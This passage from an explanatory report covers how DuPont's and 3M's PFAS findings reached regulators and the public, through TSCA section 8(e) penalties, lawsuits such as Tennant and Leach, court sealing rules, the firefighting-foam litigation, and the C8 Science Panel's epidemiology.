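The EPA's penalty policy puts no ceiling on section 8(e) fines. If the missing information directly disrupted the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk, the company owes the statutory maximum for every day of silence. The EPA put Count 1 in this category and counted from 15 June 1981 to the day Bilott's letter arrived. The daily maximum rose for inflation at the end of January 1997, so the sum has two parts:

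- 5,709 days at $25,000 = $142,725,000
- 1,495 days at $27,500 = $41,112,500
- Total = $183,837,500

DuPont had two good arguments. It could deny that withholding the cord blood result had directly disrupted anything, since the EPA already had similar data from rats. If DuPont won this point, the policy would divide the daily rate by 30, and the maximum for Count 1 would fall to $6,127,917. DuPont could also argue that no judge had ever awarded the full daily maximum under section 8(e).

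DuPont could also argue that the claim over the blood sheet had expired in 1986, because the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, counted from when the claim "first accrued". The EPA would answer that the duty to report continued, so each day DuPont failed to report was a new violation. The EPA's own appeals board had accepted this reasoning in earlier cases. But even a judge who agreed might allow penalties only for days within the five years before the complaint. That would leave 603 days at $27,500 each, or $16,582,500.

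If DuPont had won on both points, the same 603 days at a thirtieth of the rate would have come to about $553,000.

The EPA's own delay made this worse. Bilott's letter ended the period of silence in March 2001, but the five-year window for penalties kept moving forward until the agency sued. Had the EPA filed on the day the letter arrived, the window would have covered five full years of silence, with a maximum penalty of about $49 million. The agency needed some time to investigate, but waiting until July 2004 cost it roughly two-thirds of that fallback penalty.

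3M had helped to make the time limit so strict. In 1994, in a penalty case between 3M and the EPA, a federal appeals court held that the five years run from the violation, not from the day the agency discovers it. The court left an exception for fraudulent concealment, which the EPA tried to use against DuPont on Count 3. Without that exception or the theory of a continuing violation, a company that keeps quiet for five years cannot be fined, even if the EPA had no way to discover the violation. The time limit can therefore reward the silence that a duty to disclose is meant to prevent.

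DuPont and the EPA settled all eight counts in December 2005. DuPont paid $10.25 million and promised to spend $6.25 million on two projects. In the first, worth $5 million, independent laboratories would test whether nine DuPont products broke down into PFOA. The second would improve chemistry teaching and safety in schools near the plant. EPA (2005) announced the $10.25 million as the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history, and its enforcement chief, Granta Nakayama, said it was the largest "by a lot".

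The $10.25 million penalty was about 6 percent of the theoretical maximum for Count 1 alone, but it was probably a fair settlement of the case that the law allowed the EPA to bring. If the EPA had lost the argument about disruption and won everything else, the eight counts would have come to around $12 million, and it also risked losing on the time limit.

The penalty and the projects together still equalled only about six days of DuPont's revenue from products that depended on PFOA, which was roughly $1 billion a year. The EPA considered adding an amount for what DuPont had gained by not reporting, but decided against it because its method for reporting violations put that gain well below the penalty. An estimate that low cannot have included the income from selling products for two decades while the regulator lacked a key piece of evidence.

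### DuPont's answer

DuPont settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It had denied throughout that its results supported a conclusion of substantial risk, and it said the cord blood result merely confirmed the findings in rats. It also argued that the EPA's guidance was so general that each company had to use its own judgement.

The complaint about vagueness is reasonable for the tap water, because the EPA had suspended its guidance on contamination just as DuPont was deciding what to do. It is much weaker for the cord blood, because the EPA never suspended its guidance on human health, and a first human result is hard to dismiss as merely confirming what was already known.

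DuPont later acknowledged that the 2005 case had shown it was applying the wrong criteria for reporting toxicity, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom that interviewed a DuPont spokesman. In 2006 the company sent the EPA 176 previously unsubmitted rat studies, and the agency judged that 57 of them should have been reported under section 8(e). DuPont paid another $3.3 million over these in December 2010. Part of the problem may therefore have been a mistaken internal rule that reviewers applied in good faith. Even so, that one rule kept dozens of reportable studies from the EPA, and nobody outside the company could see it.

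The 2004 complaint prompted other companies to report more. The EPA recorded a significant increase in section 8(e) notices and voluntary submissions in the months after it sued. However, critics of the second settlement doubted that such fines changed behaviour for long.

### 3M's $1.5 million

3M's settlement came out of a gentler process. In June 1999 the company agreed with the EPA to audit its own compliance with TSCA, with penalties fixed in advance. In the spring of 2000, while looking into fluorochemicals, the EPA asked 3M to volunteer any unpublished studies of them that the agency did not already have. EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2006) records that 3M sent more than 600 by the end of May and another 700 by December.

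3M submitted the 1,300 or so studies as "For Your Information", a category for voluntary material that does not satisfy section 8(e). It then reviewed them itself and asked the EPA to move 34 to the section 8(e) file. The agency did not independently review those 34 or decide whether 3M should have reported them earlier. It treated each as a violation only to calculate the penalty. At the agreed rates of $15,000 per study for human data and $6,000 for anything else, 3M cannot have paid more than $510,000 for the 34.

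The full settlement was $1,521,481 for 244 counts, some of them for making chemicals without giving the required notice. According to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006), 3M disclosed all the violations voluntarily and neither admitted nor denied them. EPA reached its own conclusion on only 10 of the 244 counts.

Section 8(e) brought out some of 3M's findings. The company reported fluorochemicals in its production workers' blood, apparently in November 1980, judging by the docket numbers. In May 1998 it began reporting them in the general population's blood. Its chemists had matched the compound found in blood-bank samples to PFOS in 1975, before the duty existed. But the EPA interprets the duty as covering older information that a company reviews again once the duty is in effect, so 3M's legal position on that match depends on whether anyone there reviewed it again after the duty took effect.

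### The rules in 2026

Section 8(e) is still in force, and companies still make the first judgement about whether a risk is substantial. Congress has since ordered a one-time collection of PFAS data in defence legislation from 2020, according to Kelley Drye's *EPA Again Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting with New Exemptions and Revised Deadlines*. The EPA turned that order into a rule in October 2023 under section 8(a)(7). Every company that made or imported PFAS between 2011 and 2022 must describe how it used and disposed of them, how much it exposed its workers to them, and what effects they have on health and the environment. Companies must report this without first deciding whether a risk is substantial, which removes the weakest part of section 8(e), at least for one family of chemicals and one period.

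The EPA has postponed the start of reporting three times. It announced the first two delays in September 2024 and May 2025 (Faegre Drinker, *EPA Extends PFAS Reporting Start Date Under TSCA Section 8(a)(7)*). The second moved the start to April 2026 because, the EPA said, it needed to test its reporting software. That April, the EPA (2026) postponed the start again, until 60 days after a revised rule takes effect or 31 January 2027, whichever comes first. Companies will then have six months to file, so some data may not arrive until the end of July 2027, nearly four years after the original rule.

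The revised rule may also require less reporting. The EPA proposed new exemptions in November 2025, and Clifford Chance's *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule* (2026) lists those still under consideration in May 2026, including imported articles, by-products, impurities, low concentrations and research chemicals. Section 8(e) has no exemption for by-products, impurities or research chemicals, so a company would still have to report a finding that one of them was dangerous, but the company would again be the one to decide whether the finding showed danger.

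### Where the duty broke down

- Companies judged for themselves whether a finding was reportable, and the EPA could not see the findings they decided to keep.
- No outsider audited the files. In 1991 and again in 2000, the companies searched and sorted their own studies, and DuPont's cord blood result did not come out that way.
- Confidentiality claims could keep a report from the public, or hide which chemical it concerned, even after the EPA had received it.
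- The five-year limit could run while a finding was still hidden, so a longer silence could mean a weaker case.
- Penalties were small beside the revenue from the product, and both the largest fine and the gentlest settlement came without any admission of fault.

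## How lawsuits brought the documents out

The EPA learned of DuPont's cord blood result because cattle were dying on a farm in West Virginia. Wilbur Tennant grazed his herd along Dry Run Creek, below a landfill that DuPont had built on land it bought from his family. Foam collected in the creek, and in a home video he counted 153 dead animals. He had dissected a calf himself on camera because local vets would not return his calls. In 1998 he phoned Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and whose grandmother had known a neighbouring family (Rich, 2016, *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare*).

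### Tennant v. DuPont

Bilott sued DuPont in federal court in the summer of 1999 and began as he would have for a corporate client. He collected permits and land deeds and asked DuPont for everything it had on the landfill. None of it explained the dead cattle, because the explanation was in files about a chemical he had never heard of and so could not ask about.

DuPont and the EPA each chose three vets to study the herd, and in their December 1999 report they blamed poor nutrition, inadequate veterinary care and a lack of fly control. Bilott (2001) later wrote to the EPA that one of DuPont's three was an employee who had worked for years on C8's effects in animals. Bilott had found no sign that anyone from DuPont mentioned C8 to the rest of the team. In 1990, DuPont had measured up to 1.6 parts per million of C8 in the creek, 1,600 times the drinking water guideline it adopted a year later.

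As the trial approached, Bilott came across a letter from DuPont to the EPA that mentioned a substance called PFOA at the landfill. PFOA was not on any list of regulated chemicals. His chemistry expert vaguely remembered a trade journal article about a similar chemical, 3M's PFOS.

The EPA had probably prompted that letter. By Bilott's account, 3M reported early results of a monkey study under section 8(e) in November 1999, and the agency then pressed 3M about its fluorochemicals. It learned that DuPont was a major customer and in April 2000 asked DuPont how it used C8. In its June reply, DuPont listed Dry Run among the places where it had released the chemical. If this was the letter Bilott found, or one like it, he learned the chemical's name because of the same reporting duty that had failed to bring out the cord blood result.

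Bilott asked DuPont for everything it had on PFOA, and DuPont refused. In the autumn of 2000 he asked the court to order the company to comply, and the judge did so over its protests. DuPont sent dozens of boxes holding more than 110,000 unsorted pages, some of them half a century old. Bilott spent months on his office floor sorting them by date. Rich writes that DuPont seemed not to have realised what it had handed over.

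The Tennants must have known part of the story before the boxes came, because by August 2000 they had told DuPont they knew about C8 in the town of Lubeck's wells. DuPont then drafted a notice for Lubeck's water utility to send to its customers. Bilott complained that the notice gave only the recent, lower readings and left out earlier ones above DuPont's own guideline. Still, the Tennants' lawsuit over their cows was at least part of the reason the public first learned of C8 in its tap water.

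The Tennants and DuPont settled in 2001. No court ever decided what had killed the cattle.

### The letter of 6 March 2001

Bilott did not wait for the settlement to be final. His letter to the EPA ran to 972 pages with its 136 exhibits, and he also sent it to the US attorney general and to West Virginia's environmental and health agencies. He asked them to step into the lawsuit, close the landfill and regulate C8. He also gave notice that the Tennants meant to sue again on behalf of a wider class. (The EPA's settlement memorandum, EPA (2005), describes the papers as coming from a class action, but Bilott had not yet filed one.)

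The letter had an effect before he sent it. DuPont received a draft in November 2000, and the following January it sent the EPA revised figures on its use and release of C8.

After the letter went out, DuPont asked a federal court to bar Bilott from giving the government what he had found in the case, but the court refused. Meanwhile, a DuPont lawyer wrote to the EPA claiming business confidentiality for only five of the exhibits (Malinowski, 2001). DuPont was apparently trying to keep far more from the regulator than it was willing to claim was confidential.

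The cord blood result was easy to miss. A footnote on the letter's fifth page mentions two babies with birth defects and cites exhibit 13. When the agency prepared its case on the cord blood, it listed the letter as its own exhibit 1 and, of the letter's exhibits, attached a paper copy of only exhibit 13, according to the prehearing filing, EPA (2016).

In July 2001 the EPA's regional office asked DuPont for information on its use of the chemical, and DuPont acknowledged in its reply that Bilott's letter had partly prompted the request. Years later, when Rich asked DuPont for evidence that it had volunteered health information to the EPA, the company gave him two letters, from 1982 and 1992. Both were to West Virginia agencies, and both cited studies that cast doubt on a link between PFOA and illness.

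### Leach v. DuPont

Joseph Kiger, a night-school teacher, was one of the Lubeck customers who got the notice. He called several state and local offices and learned nothing. Then a scientist at the EPA's regional office sent him information about the Tennant lawsuit, and he called Bilott. In August 2001 they filed *Leach v. DuPont*, a class action for people with C8 in their water, in a West Virginia state court.

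DuPont (2001) said in a November statement that more than 50 years of use had shown "no known adverse health effects".

Unlike the Tennant case, which had been about one landfill, Leach was about what C8 did to people, so the lawyers could ask for the company's medical research and question its staff about it under oath. The Intercept, a news site, reported in 2016 that the suit had produced years of research on health effects and depositions on how DuPont had kept the chemical from being regulated by the EPA. A Wood County Circuit Court judge also ordered West Virginia's environmental agency to open its computers to the plaintiffs' experts so that they could recover deleted files on C8.

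The most damaging documents came from DuPont's lawyers. In May 2004, West Virginia's Supreme Court voted 5–0 to unseal them, according to the Associated Press article *Court unseals memos concerning suit over chemical contamination*. John Bowman, an in-house lawyer, had written in November 2000 that the company's "story is not a good one" because its emissions into the river had kept growing despite internal commitments to cut them. He said he and a colleague had been unable to get company officials to discuss the issue meaningfully. A second memo listed keeping the issue out of the press as one of DuPont's goals.

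DuPont argued that the papers were privileged and that it had released them by accident. Its lawyer said they contained individuals' opinions, not the company's. That is a reasonable point about Bowman's prediction of how a jury would react, but Bowman also reported the fact that emissions had risen.

DuPont settled in September 2004, the month the trial was due to start. The settlement paid for a study of the residents' health and barred them from suing over illnesses until the study's scientists had reported.

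### Two cases against 3M

Soon afterwards Bilott and other lawyers brought a very similar case against 3M for Minnesotans with PFAS in their wells. In 2005 the judge, Mary Hannon, sealed more than 500,000 documents, according to The Intercept. She ruled that Minnesota law did not allow a class to claim medical monitoring, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not mention that the chemicals might be harmful. A jury found for 3M in 2009. We can learn little from the verdict about the chemicals or 3M's conduct, because jurors heard no evidence on whether the contamination was dangerous.

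Lori Swanson sued 3M for the state of Minnesota in 2010. 3M spent four years trying to have the state's law firm disqualified because the firm had once represented 3M on related matters. A judge rejected the attempt in 2016. The case produced 27 million pages of documents, more than 200 times as many as were in the boxes that filled Bilott's office. Swanson told Congress that it also produced about 200 depositions and more than 1,500 court filings.

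Few people would have read the documents if they had stayed with the lawyers. A Minnesota plaintiff must show a judge some evidence that the defendant deserves punitive damages before asking for them. So in 2017 the state filed a long chronology of what 3M had known and when. It wanted $5 billion in punitive damages, according to Breuer, Cummings and colleagues (2024) in *Planet PFAS*.

In February 2018, on the morning of the trial, 3M settled for $850 million plus up to $40 million for short-term water supplies. The money was for natural resources because Swanson had concluded that she could not sue over people's illnesses. Her office put the trial exhibits on its website anyway, which is why outsiders can read Crawford's record of his phone call with Guy.

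3M's lawyer, William Brewer, told The Intercept in 2016 that the company denied every charge. He said the state had permitted all of 3M's conduct and that no scientific evidence linked environmental exposure to ill health. He also credited the company with leaving the business long before its competitors.

Taft, Bilott's firm, says on its website that lawyers questioned dozens of 3M's witnesses and experts in the first Minnesota case, and that the state later used many of the documents from that case in its own. If so, sealing delayed the release of those documents by up to 13 years, until a plaintiff with a state's powers and resources had pursued them.

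### Where discovery stops

People sue only when they suspect something. Tennant had seen foam and dead cattle. The people drinking the water had no such warning, and Kiger learned of the contamination from a note in his water bill. If a test found a risk in an AI model that had not yet visibly hurt anyone, outsiders would have just as little to sue over.

Cost is another barrier. Bilott worked on Leach for three years before his firm received a share of $21.7 million in fees, and the firm would have received nothing if DuPont had won. Lawyers who work on these terms can afford to take only cases with large potential damages.

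These fees also attract criticism. At a House hearing in September 2019, the senior Republican, James Comer, asked Bilott what he had earned, and worried that litigation delayed a solution. Matthew Hardin, a Virginia prosecutor, said that state attorneys general who hire outside firms for a share of the winnings have a reason to pursue private gain, and that they resist requests for records of the arrangements. Bilott replied that without the litigation "we would not know any of this today". He overstated the case for 3M, which had told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in the general population's blood. But he was right about DuPont's cord blood result, which the company had left out of two searches of its own files. The fees may well influence which documents lawyers look for and publish, but they do not make the documents less genuine.

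A settlement ends the plaintiff's right to demand documents from the company. After the Tennants settled, DuPont no longer had to answer Bilott's requests in that case, and the EPA might never have seen the papers if he had not already sent them. Companies also have the most reason to settle just before a trial, when lawyers are about to read their documents aloud in open court.

### What judges weigh before they seal

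Federal rules let a judge order secrecy for "good cause" for documents that the parties exchange but do not file. The US Supreme Court held in 1984, in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, that such orders do not violate free speech. In big cases judges usually sign an umbrella order that lets each side stamp its own papers confidential. A judge reviews a paper only if somebody challenges the stamp. Courts accept this because they could not check millions of pages one at a time, but it means the company makes the first decision about secrecy, much as it does under section 8(e).

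When someone does object, the judge has to weigh the interests for and against secrecy. A federal appeals court set out the best-known list of factors in *Pansy v. Borough of Stroudsburg* (1994). The factors include whether disclosure would invade someone's privacy or merely cause embarrassment, whether the information is important to public health and safety, and whether sharing it with people in other lawsuits would make those suits fairer and more efficient. Embarrassment is a weak reason for a company to keep documents secret, but privacy can be a strong one, as it is with users' ChatGPT logs.

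The test for keeping a document secret becomes stricter once a party files it with the court, because the public has a right to see court records. In the federal circuit that handles the firefighting-foam cases, a judge must give public notice of a request to seal, consider milder options and state specific reasons. The result is often a compromise. PacerMonitor's *Mason et al v 3M Company et al*, a copy of a court docket, shows that in April 2023 the judge ordered the defendants to file the unredacted version of a motion under seal.

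Some states go further. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars court orders that conceal a public hazard, makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable, and lets the press challenge such orders and agreements. Texas presumes that court records are open, including unfiled documents that concern a probable danger to public health or safety. Senator Herb Kohl proposed a federal version several times, but Congress never passed it.

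These laws are weakest when research on a hazard is new. Florida defines a public hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. In 2005, 3M could have argued that nobody had shown that PFAS had injured anyone, while the evidence that might have rebutted this was in the sealed papers. The Texas test, which requires a probable effect, suits an emerging risk better.

How often judges seal safety evidence is hard to measure. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, reported in 2004 that fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases had a sealed settlement agreement, but that figure covers every kind of civil case and counts only settlements filed with the court. In a 2019 investigation, Reuters examined more relevant cases, the 115 largest groups of defective-product lawsuits over about 20 years. It found that judges had sealed evidence bearing on public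 health or safety in about half of them, and had given no explanation in 85 percent of those. Hannon's order was therefore not unusual, and judges often skip the weighing that the law requires.

### How one case feeds the next

A document that becomes public can be useful for decades if people can find it. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, began with the tobacco companies' internal papers and now also holds the DuPont papers that Gaber and colleagues analysed. Columbia University and the City University of New York run a similar archive, ToxicDocs, where anyone can read Malinowski's letter and the Wood County order.

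The tobacco collection is so large partly because settlements in 1998 required the companies to publish what they had handed over in lawsuits. The PFAS papers reached the archives more haphazardly. A lawyer gave some to film-makers, a state posted its exhibits, and campaigners copied court filings.

Lawyers are the other main users of the documents. A plaintiff's lawyer who starts with exhibits from an earlier case knows which studies to request and which scientists to question. Bilott did not know this in 1999. Taft says that the Tennant case led to Leach, and Leach to suits in New Jersey and Minnesota. It also says that Bilott gave the state of Minnesota further papers on what 3M had told DuPont about cancer. Taft is promoting its own work here, but the order of the cases supports its account of how one led to the next.

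Defendants can also reuse documents from earlier cases. When a water supplier in Little Hocking, Ohio, sued DuPont, it complained that DuPont was relying largely on what it had produced in earlier PFOA cases and refused to update most of its old searches. That would leave out any documents the earlier searches had missed.

### The firefighting-foam litigation

The largest set of cases concerns a foam that airports and military bases sprayed on fuel fires for decades. In December 2018 the federal panel on multidistrict litigation sent 90 lawsuits over polluted water to Judge Richard Gergel in South Carolina. Breuer and colleagues report that he had about 10,000 cases by the end of 2024. The plaintiffs include states, water suppliers, property owners and people who blame the foam for illnesses. The defendants include 3M, DuPont and Tyco, a maker of firefighting equipment.

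What the companies knew also affected whether they could claim immunity as government contractors. They argued that they were immune because they had made the foam to military specifications, but that defence fails if a manufacturer knew of a danger and did not warn the government. In September 2022 Gergel refused to end the cases on this ground. He found a real dispute over whether the companies had told federal agencies about the risks in time, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *PFAS Litigation Update*. The ruling allowed more than 2,500 cases to continue, based on the figure for that month in The National Law Review's *MDL For PFAS AFFF Sees Long-Awaited Government Contractor Ruling* (2022). To use this defence, a contractor therefore has to be able to prove that it disclosed the risk.

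By February 2022, 3M had handed over 756,797 documents, and the plaintiffs were seeking others it had not. The Plaintiffs Executive Committee asked for the files of Lewis Lehr, 3M's chief executive from 1979 to 1986, in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery from Defendant 3M Company* (2022). 3M said it had searched twice and found only an irrelevant laboratory notebook, and that Lehr had left long ago. The plaintiffs answered that 3M had kept about 29,000 other documents from his years in charge, including paperwork for the company plane. They had found 283 documents that mentioned him.

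Those documents show why the plaintiffs wanted the rest. In 1978, according to the motion, Lehr asked for an outside expert to check 3M's view that the fluorochemicals in people's blood were not reportable under section 8(e). In April 1979, nine 3M employees flew to see two experts. Harold Hodge, a toxicologist in San Francisco, told them that "we could have a serious problem". Jerry Mitchell, in Houston, said some of the symptoms in the test animals resembled those that carcinogens cause. The plaintiffs say both remarks appeared in drafts of 3M's minutes but not in the final versions.

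The motion accuses Lehr of deciding to withhold information from the EPA. The passages it quotes show that he ordered the review, but not who made that decision, which his own files might have shown.

John Gerber, whom 3M chose to speak for the company, gave firmer evidence. He agreed under oath in 2021 that by 1980 3M had information that PFOS accumulated in the body, was widespread in the general population's blood and had killed monkeys. He added that the company had compared this information with the EPA's criteria and decided it did not show a substantial risk. His testimony largely settles that 3M considered its blood findings again after the reporting duty took effect in 1977 and decided not to report them. Gerber's point that the decision took judgement is fair, but these three facts together are close to what the EPA's guidance describes.

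In a similar dispute in North Carolina, a court-appointed referee ordered companies affiliated with the old DuPont to hand over the contents of 36 boxes, according to Mealey's *Judge Says DuPont Must Produce Material Held In 36 Boxes*.

Most of the money so far has gone to water suppliers. Gergel postponed their first trial, over the wells of Stuart, Florida, on the morning it was due to open in June 2023 because a settlement was close. In early 2024 he approved settlements of up to $12.5 billion with 3M and $1.2 billion with DuPont and two related companies. Tyco agreed to pay $750 million and the chemical company BASF $316 million.

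In 2025 New Jersey reached its own settlements, with 3M for up to $450 million and with DuPont and its related companies for what Taft valued at more than $2 billion. Because the water suppliers settled before any jury heard their case, many of the 3M papers the public has seen from this litigation were exhibits that lawyers attached to motions.

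## How epidemiology turned exposure into proof

The documents Bilott obtained showed that DuPont had suspected C8 of harming people, but not that C8 had made any of the neighbours ill. Kidney cancer and high cholesterol also occur where the water is clean. To win damages for an illness, a resident would first have had to prove general causation, meaning that C8 can cause that illness, and in 2004 there was very little research on people to support such a claim. The Leach settlement paid for more research and committed both sides to accept the results.

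### The bargain

The parties jointly chose three independent epidemiologists, scientists who study patterns of disease in populations, to form the C8 Science Panel: Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that on the available evidence "it is more likely than not that there is a link" between C8 and the disease among class members. This is close to the ordinary standard of proof in a civil trial, and lower than the one scientists usually apply before calling something a cause.

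The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Evidentiary Motions Order No. 9* (2016) sets out the legal consequences of the panel's findings. If the panel linked C8 to a disease, DuPont could not contest general causation in any class member's lawsuit over that disease, though it could still argue that something else had caused that person's illness. If the panel found no link, class members permanently lost the right to sue over the disease, even if later research linked it to C8. Class members could not sue over an illness during the panel's seven years of work. DuPont paid more than $20 million for the research.

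Both sides could accept these terms because neither knew which diseases would end up on which list.

### Testing 69,000 people

*The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) reports that the settlement was worth $107 million. According to the Sixth Circuit, $70 million of this went to class members, who voted to make their payments depend on a medical examination. Each person received $150 for completing a health survey and another $250 for giving blood.

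To qualify, people had to show that they had drunk water containing 0.05 parts per billion of C8 or more for at least a year between 1950 and December 2004, at home, work or school. That threshold was 3,000 times lower than the level the EPA had accepted in 2002, but more than 12 times today's limit.

Brookmar, a company set up for the purpose and supervised by the court, put temporary clinics in each of the six water districts and enrolled 69,030 people over 13 months in 2005 and 2006. Frisbee and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of the districts' residents took part. High participation matters because the chemical would have looked more dangerous than it was if mainly sick people had come forward. Participants' median blood PFOA was 28 nanograms per millilitre, several times the national figure.

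A second laboratory rechecked some of the blood samples and found that the original laboratory's readings from the first four months were about 30 percent too high. The original laboratory retested around 25,000 samples. Without the second laboratory's check, an error in the study's central measurement might have gone unnoticed.

### Working out past exposure

A blood test in 2005 shows recent exposure, but a cancer diagnosed in 1995 could only have been caused by exposure before then. The panel's researchers therefore estimated each person's blood level for every year back to 1952. They used the plant's C8 releases, wind patterns, river flow and groundwater movement to estimate how much of the chemical had reached each water supply. They combined this with people's past addresses and how much tap water they drank, then modelled how the body absorbs and sheds C8. For plant workers they added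 estimates for each job, based on more than 2,000 blood measurements.

Researchers tested their model of past PFOA exposure against blood samples from 2005 and 2006. *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults* (Barry, Winquist and Steenland, 2013) reports a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and measured levels among residents who had never worked at the plant. That is good for a reconstruction spanning decades, but the model still misestimated many individuals' exposure. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller.

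Another strength of the design was that illness could hardly have led people to drink more C8. Where they lived largely determined how much they drank, and they did not know it was in the water.

### The six links, and kidney cancer in detail

After 11 studies, the panel announced probable links in 2011 and 2012 with six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease
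- diagnosed high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia

It found no probable link for some 50 others.

Kidney cancer shows how much judgement went into these decisions. The researchers followed 32,254 adults and compared four groups, divided by estimated total exposure over the years. The hazard ratio is a group's kidney cancer rate divided by the rate in the least exposed group. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

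| Exposure group | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.00 | comparison group |
| Second | 1.23 | 0.70–2.17 |
| Third | 1.48 | 0.84–2.60 |
| Highest | 1.58 | 0.88–2.84 |

The risk rises at each step, as one would expect if C8 caused the disease. But every confidence interval includes 1.00 (no difference in risk), and there were only 105 cases. Barry and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 18 times in 100. When they ignored exposure in the ten years before diagnosis, the pattern became less regular.

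The study probably also missed some deaths, because residents had to be alive in 2005 to join and only about 70 percent of kidney cancer patients survive five years. If heavily exposed patients were more likely to have died, the true effect was larger than the estimate. The comparison group had drunk contaminated water as well, which would hide part of any effect.

The panel had other evidence. In *Perfluorooctanoic Acid Exposure and Cancer Outcomes in a Contaminated Community* (2013), Vieira, Hoffman and colleagues mapped cancers across 13 counties and found about twice the odds of kidney cancer in the two most exposed groups in Ohio, but no association at lower exposures. Among plant workers, deaths from kidney cancer were highest in the most exposed quarter. But the 32 cases diagnosed after the health survey showed no clear trend, and the residents' overall rate was only slightly above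 the national one. In its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012), the C8 Science Panel reviewed all of this and decided that a link was more likely than not. That was a reasonable reading of mixed evidence under the standard the parties had chosen, but many scientists would have asked for more before calling C8 a cause.

Later research has not settled the question. The three panel members and their collaborators reviewed newer studies in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). They judged that the evidence had become somewhat stronger for kidney cancer and weaker for thyroid disease, and they considered the link with cholesterol consistent. In one of the panel's own studies, people whose PFOA levels fell the most also tended to have the largest falls in cholesterol.

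*The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, a critical review from 2025, disputes the kidney and thyroid links. It cites a study of 3M's workers in which kidney cancer deaths were about half the expected number, though the confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 1.16. It also notes that a National Cancer Institute study found a higher risk with more PFOA, but the result was no longer statistically significant when researchers compared exposure groups and adjusted for other PFAS. These are fair criticisms, and IARC also considers the human evidence limited. But the settlement agreement did not let anyone reopen a finding, whether it was for or against a link.

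### The trials and the $670.7 million

About 3,500 people then sued. Each had to show that they belonged to the class, that they had one of the six conditions, and that C8 had been a substantial contributing factor in their own case.

The third point was still hard to prove. If the kidney cancer hazard ratio of 1.58 were exactly right and the least exposed group had no extra risk, C8 would account for 0.58 of every 1.58 cases in the most exposed group, or about 37 percent. On those numbers alone, a kidney cancer patient's illness was probably not due to C8. For testicular cancer, the ratio in the most exposed group was 3.17, which gives 68 percent, although it rests on only 17 cases. Plaintiffs addressed this problem with medical experts who ruled out the other possible causes of a patient's illness one by one.

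DuPont chose Carla Bartlett's kidney cancer case as one of the test trials and lost it. David Freeman, who had testicular cancer, won $5.1 million plus $500,000 in punitive damages. Of the other four test cases, DuPont settled three and the plaintiffs withdrew one. In the next trial a jury awarded Kenneth Vigneron, another testicular cancer patient, $2 million before punitive damages. His tap water had contained 20 to 116 times the threshold level.

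DuPont's main complaint was that the judge had read the agreement too broadly. He treated the 0.05 threshold as enough for general causation, so the company could not argue that a plaintiff's dose was too low to cause cancer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called this a mistake about causation in a brief described on its *Bartlett v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company* page. The complaint has some scientific merit, because the panel's evidence was mostly about risk rising with exposure and included little about someone who had drunk water at the threshold for a single year. It is weaker as a matter of contract, because DuPont had agreed to a definition that covered everyone in the class.

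An appeals court might have resolved the point in Bartlett's case, but DuPont settled first. In February 2017, DuPont (2017) announced that it and Chemours would each pay half of $670.7 million to end about 3,550 lawsuits, including those that juries had already decided. The average was about $189,000 a case. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

Some class members fell ill or sued later. In Travis Abbott's case, the judge ruled that DuPont could not reargue issues it had lost in all three earlier trials, such as whether it should have foreseen harm. The jury awarded Abbott $40 million but could not agree on a woman's kidney cancer claim tried at the same time. The Supreme Court declined to review Abbott's verdict, as the docket of *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Travis Abbott* shows. Taft puts the later settlements at $83 million in 2021 and $58.5 million in 2024.

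### Why the companies' worker studies showed less

3M and DuPont had studied their own workers for decades. Those workers had far more PFOA in their blood than people living nearby, so one might expect the harm to show up in them first.

3M's *Mortality Among Employees of a Perfluorooctanoic Acid Production Plant*, published in 1993, followed 1,339 men and 245 women who had worked in the chemical division of the Cottage Grove site. Ten years of work in PFOA production was associated with a 3.3-fold increase in prostate cancer deaths. A later update found no excess of cancer deaths compared with Minnesota as a whole, but prostate cancer deaths still rose with exposure inside the plant. The risk in the most exposed group was 6.6 times that of the unexposed, but the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 37.7) because only two men in that group had died of the disease.

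DuPont's study of the Washington Works, published in 2008, reported no statistically significant excess of any cancer, although a worker study the company gave the EPA in 2003 had reported a significant excess of kidney cancer. In the 2008 study, 12 workers had died of kidney cancer, 1.8 times the number expected from death rates among other DuPont employees in the region. A 13th death would have made the excess significant by the usual test.

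A study of that size would usually miss a moderate effect. If C8 had raised every worker's risk by 58 percent, as in the residents' top group, about ten or eleven deaths would be expected, and 13 or more would occur only about a quarter of the time. The finding of "no significant excess" was therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

The results also depend on the comparison group. People with jobs are on average healthier than the general population, because serious illness keeps people out of work. This healthy worker effect can make a dangerous workplace look safe. At Washington Works, the kidney cancer ratio was 1.8 compared with other DuPont workers but 1.5 compared with all Americans. The effect is stronger for heart and lung disease. *Quantification of the healthy worker effect* notes that it is probably weak for cancers, so small numbers were likely the bigger problem here.

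In *Cohort Mortality Study of Workers Exposed to Perfluorooctanoic Acid*, Steenland and Woskie (2012) studied the same plant again with six more years of records. They found no kidney cancer deaths beyond the 12 already recorded, and the overall ratio of observed to expected deaths fell to 1.28. But they also estimated the level of PFOA in each worker's blood over time, which let them compare workers by exposure. In the most exposed quarter, kidney cancer deaths were 2.66 times the expected number, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 5.24.

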